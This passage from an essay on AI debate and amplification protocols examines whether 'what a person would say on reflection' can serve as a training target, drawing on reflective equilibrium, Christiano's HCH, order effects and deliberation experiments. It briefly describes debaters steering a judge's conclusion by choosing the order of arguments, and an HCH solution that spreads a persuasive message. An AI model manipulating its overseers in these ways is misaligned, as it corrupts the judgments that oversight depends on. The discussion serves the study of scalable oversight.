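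Wide equilibrium is appealing as a standard for a protocol because it gives the leaves a meaning (what Grace would say in equilibrium), explains how her present answer can be wrong, and gives her a way to deal with contradictions. It also resembles ideal-observer theories, but replaces the impossible observer with a process that a real person can begin. In 2019, Irving and Askell similarly argued that the target for training AI systems should be the answers people would give after reflection, because their immediate answers are affected by biases, gaps in knowledge and limits on how much they can hold in mind. They hoped that people who couldn't find a good answer by themselves would still recognise good reasoning.

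### A billion days of thought

Christiano, who co-invented both debate and amplification, has proposed a more precise definition of the answer a person would give after a great deal of reflection. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult more copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and said it was the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though it had plenty of problems.

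If each copy gets one day and may ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels of copies contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could pass along references to long documents as well as short messages. The reader who had asked him about it wasn't convinced, because nobody can become fluent in calculus in one day.

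The definition also allows the copies to go on asking each other forever without anyone answering, which happens if Hugh passes every question on unchanged. He can prevent this by asking only smaller questions than the one he received. Without such a rule, several different machines can satisfy the definition. One of them might reply to everything with a message so persuasive that whoever reads it passes it on. That machine would predict Hugh accurately but be a terrible guide to his values. Christiano agreed that ruling out bad solutions like this one would take work.

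Another weakness of HCH for leaf (b) is that every copy is Hugh. A million Hughs can find facts and contradictions he has missed, but if he looks down on old people, they all do. A day may also be too short for some kinds of moral change. McGrath mentions how quickly American opinion about same-sex couples changed over the 1990s, and thinks one reason was that people everybody loved came out as gay. Reading a summary that says gay people are much like anyone else would not give a copy of Hugh that experience.

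Christiano pointed out that the more guarded Hugh is about the answers he gets back, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less capable it will be. If he trusts the machine completely, he has no protection against misleading answers.

### Can reflection make a prejudice tidier?

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected in 2010 that a person could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and end up with monstrous beliefs. Suppose somebody judges that killing people at random is morally required. If he is calm, informed and confident, this counts as a considered judgment under Rawls's conditions, and he can then find principles that match it.

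Defenders make two replies. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon emphasises that the justification comes from the process of testing judgments, not from the initial judgments. Knight compares the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism. Such a scientist may follow every procedure and still reach unreasonable findings, but few people would conclude that science is worthless.

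These replies are reasonable if the question is whether the method is good for philosophers. But a protocol's designers need to know whether a particular judge's equilibrium is correct, and the comparison with science helps less with that question. Other scientists can show the creationist fossils that contradict his belief, whereas someone who thinks old people matter less can accept many facts about them without meeting one that contradicts his view.

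Most defenders of the method oppose screening out unreasonable judgments beforehand, because whoever does the screening has to decide which judgments are unreasonable before the reflection that was supposed to show it. Letting every judgment in gives the method a chance to work. Rawls let people discard judgments they had little confidence in, but Knight objects that this could make matters worse. For example, a man on the far right may feel only a weak and hesitant attraction to equality, yet that is the judgment most likely to improve his views.

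### Whichever argument came first

Reflection can also lead the same person to different conclusions, depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. Suppose Grace accepts a new principle whenever it is consistent with the principles she already holds, and changes her verdicts on particular cases to fit. If she first hears a good argument that everybody has an equal claim regardless of age, she accepts it and gives up her view that a child should get a kidney before a man of 80. If she first hears a good argument that kidneys should go where they do the most good, she keeps that view, and later rejects the argument for equal claims because it conflicts with the principle she has accepted. Both conclusions are stable, so a debater who chose the order of the arguments would determine her enlightened judgment.

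Real people are more flexible than this, since they can reconsider a principle. Rawls still accepted that the starting point and "the course of reflection itself" might affect where a person ends up, but he set the question aside. Scanlon advises two people with different equilibria to compare how they got there and ask, at each point where they diverged, who made the better choice. If neither can fault the other, he thinks both views may be equally justified. He calls this pluralism rather than relativism, because the judgment that two views are equally justified can itself be objective.

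Philosophers can accept this result, but a protocol that needs a yes or a no can't use it without a further rule. The region could run several copies of the process from different starting points, with the arguments in different orders, and count only the answers they all reach. This would at least expose the cases in which the order decided the answer. It would not show that the shared answers were correct, because all the starting points may share a mistake.

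### When everybody is wrong

For most of recorded history, societies practised slavery, and many thoughtful people defended it. McGrath explains that such errors are hard to see from inside because many otherwise good people take part in the practice, which looks like evidence that it is acceptable. Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree would have counted in favour of slavery.

Rawls's other conditions would have counted against it. He excluded any test of competence based on race or class, and he required the judge to imagine the interests of everyone affected, including the enslaved, as her own. Whether this would have been enough depends on how honestly judges applied the condition, and slaveholders had elaborate theories about why other people's interests mattered less.

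Some evidence suggests that reflection can lead people to better moral views before most of their society accepts them. Jeremy Bentham took the suffering of animals seriously long before most people did, and John Stuart Mill argued for women's rights. McGrath thinks that systematic reasoning sometimes helped. Bentham believed that suffering is what matters, noticed that animals suffer, and concluded that their suffering matters too. He and Mill were utilitarians, and she accepts that a good record on such questions would count in favour of their theory, though one would have to compare it with the records of rival theories.

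But the people who score these records use today's moral views. If those views contain a mistake, we will give a low score to a reformer who sees it. The list also omits people whose careful reasoning led to conclusions we now find repellent, because nobody remembers them as reformers.

This matters more for an AI system than for a philosopher. Suppose a government in 1800 had trained a system to predict what its most respected judges would say on reflection, then stopped consulting the judges. The system might have answered moral questions accurately by that standard for decades, even as the judges' grandchildren came to hold different views.

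### How fast does philosophy move?

Dai has a related worry that a debate may raise questions of a kind people have never considered. People handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow, and he doubts that it would work well under much pressure from systems that are trying to win. He also thinks that people readily accept bad philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. His example is the split between analytic and continental philosophy, which have developed separately for about a century.

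Formal theories might speed things up, since computers could check their consequences. But Dai notes that proposals that looked good at first, such as formal theories of rational choice and inductive reasoning, have often turned out to be flawed. He knew of no formal solution to a philosophical problem that had clearly held up over time.

Irving was more hopeful. He compared these theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well at ordinary speeds and sizes. Dai objected that we can see the formal theories fail on some questions, but we can't say exactly where they are reliable. Irving answered that physicists knew the range in which they had tested Newton's theory long before they had a better one. He argued that a debate could similarly establish that a question lies outside the range where a moral theory deserves confidence, and the system would then decline to answer it.

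Rawls's preference for ordinary cases gives at least a rough boundary for everyday moral judgment. Most people have practice with promises, fair shares and taking turns, but none with populations of a trillion or 33 million years of mild pain. The boundary wouldn't help with (b), though, because people still disagree about rationing by age even though the question is familiar.

### Does talking it over improve moral opinions?

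There is good evidence that discussion changes people's minds, and some evidence that it makes them more accurate about facts. AISI cites an experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018), who asked 5,180 people in a live audience factual questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. Discussion did not improve accuracy in Carro and colleagues' juries, so the benefit depends on the task.

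On moral and political questions, researchers can measure how far opinions move but not whether they move closer to the truth. Navajas and colleagues ran a second experiment, *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), in which nearly 3,900 people in two countries rated how acceptable a controversial act was, then discussed it in groups of three. The groups that reached agreement often had one member who was confident in a moderate view and two who held extreme views without confidence. The confident moderates had the most influence on the group's answer. This helps explain how a compromise forms, but the moderate answer isn't always right, since a confident moderate in 1800 might have proposed treating slaves more kindly instead of freeing them.

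The outcome of deliberation depends heavily on who takes part. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Residents of Boulder, a liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a conservative one, talked in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, even when they gave their opinions anonymously afterwards.

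Mixed groups can do the opposite. James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues reported in 2021 on America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered voters from across the United States for a long weekend. The participants read briefing papers, talked in moderated small groups, and questioned experts from both sides. Their views on the most divisive policies moved closer together, unlike those of a control group. Among Republicans, for example, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%.

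A shift of 39 points in four days is larger than most of the effects of wording and rhetoric. It could mean that people's ordinary opinions are badly informed and that reflection greatly improves them, or that opinions follow the briefing papers, the moderators and the other participants. The organisers had the briefing papers checked for balance, and the participants heard from people the policies would affect. Both facts favour the first explanation. But the Colorado groups also reflected, and their opinions moved apart.

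AI systems can now take part in the process. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to read people's opinions on a political question and draft a statement that the whole group might accept. In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups often ended up less divided. A mediator like this could make reflection much cheaper to organise. But it would also write the text that everyone reflects on, so the region would have to trust it not to favour one side.

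The region could test how much the arrangements matter for (b) by running twenty deliberations, some with mostly older participants and some with mostly younger ones, with briefing papers by different authors and the arguments in different orders. With 25 people in each, this would take 500 participants, about as many as America in One Room. If eighteen or more groups reached the same answer, "what people here would say on reflection" would have a fairly definite meaning, and the region could estimate Grace's error rate by comparing her answers with theirs. If the groups split by age or briefing author, no such standard would exist for (b), and ε would be undefined.
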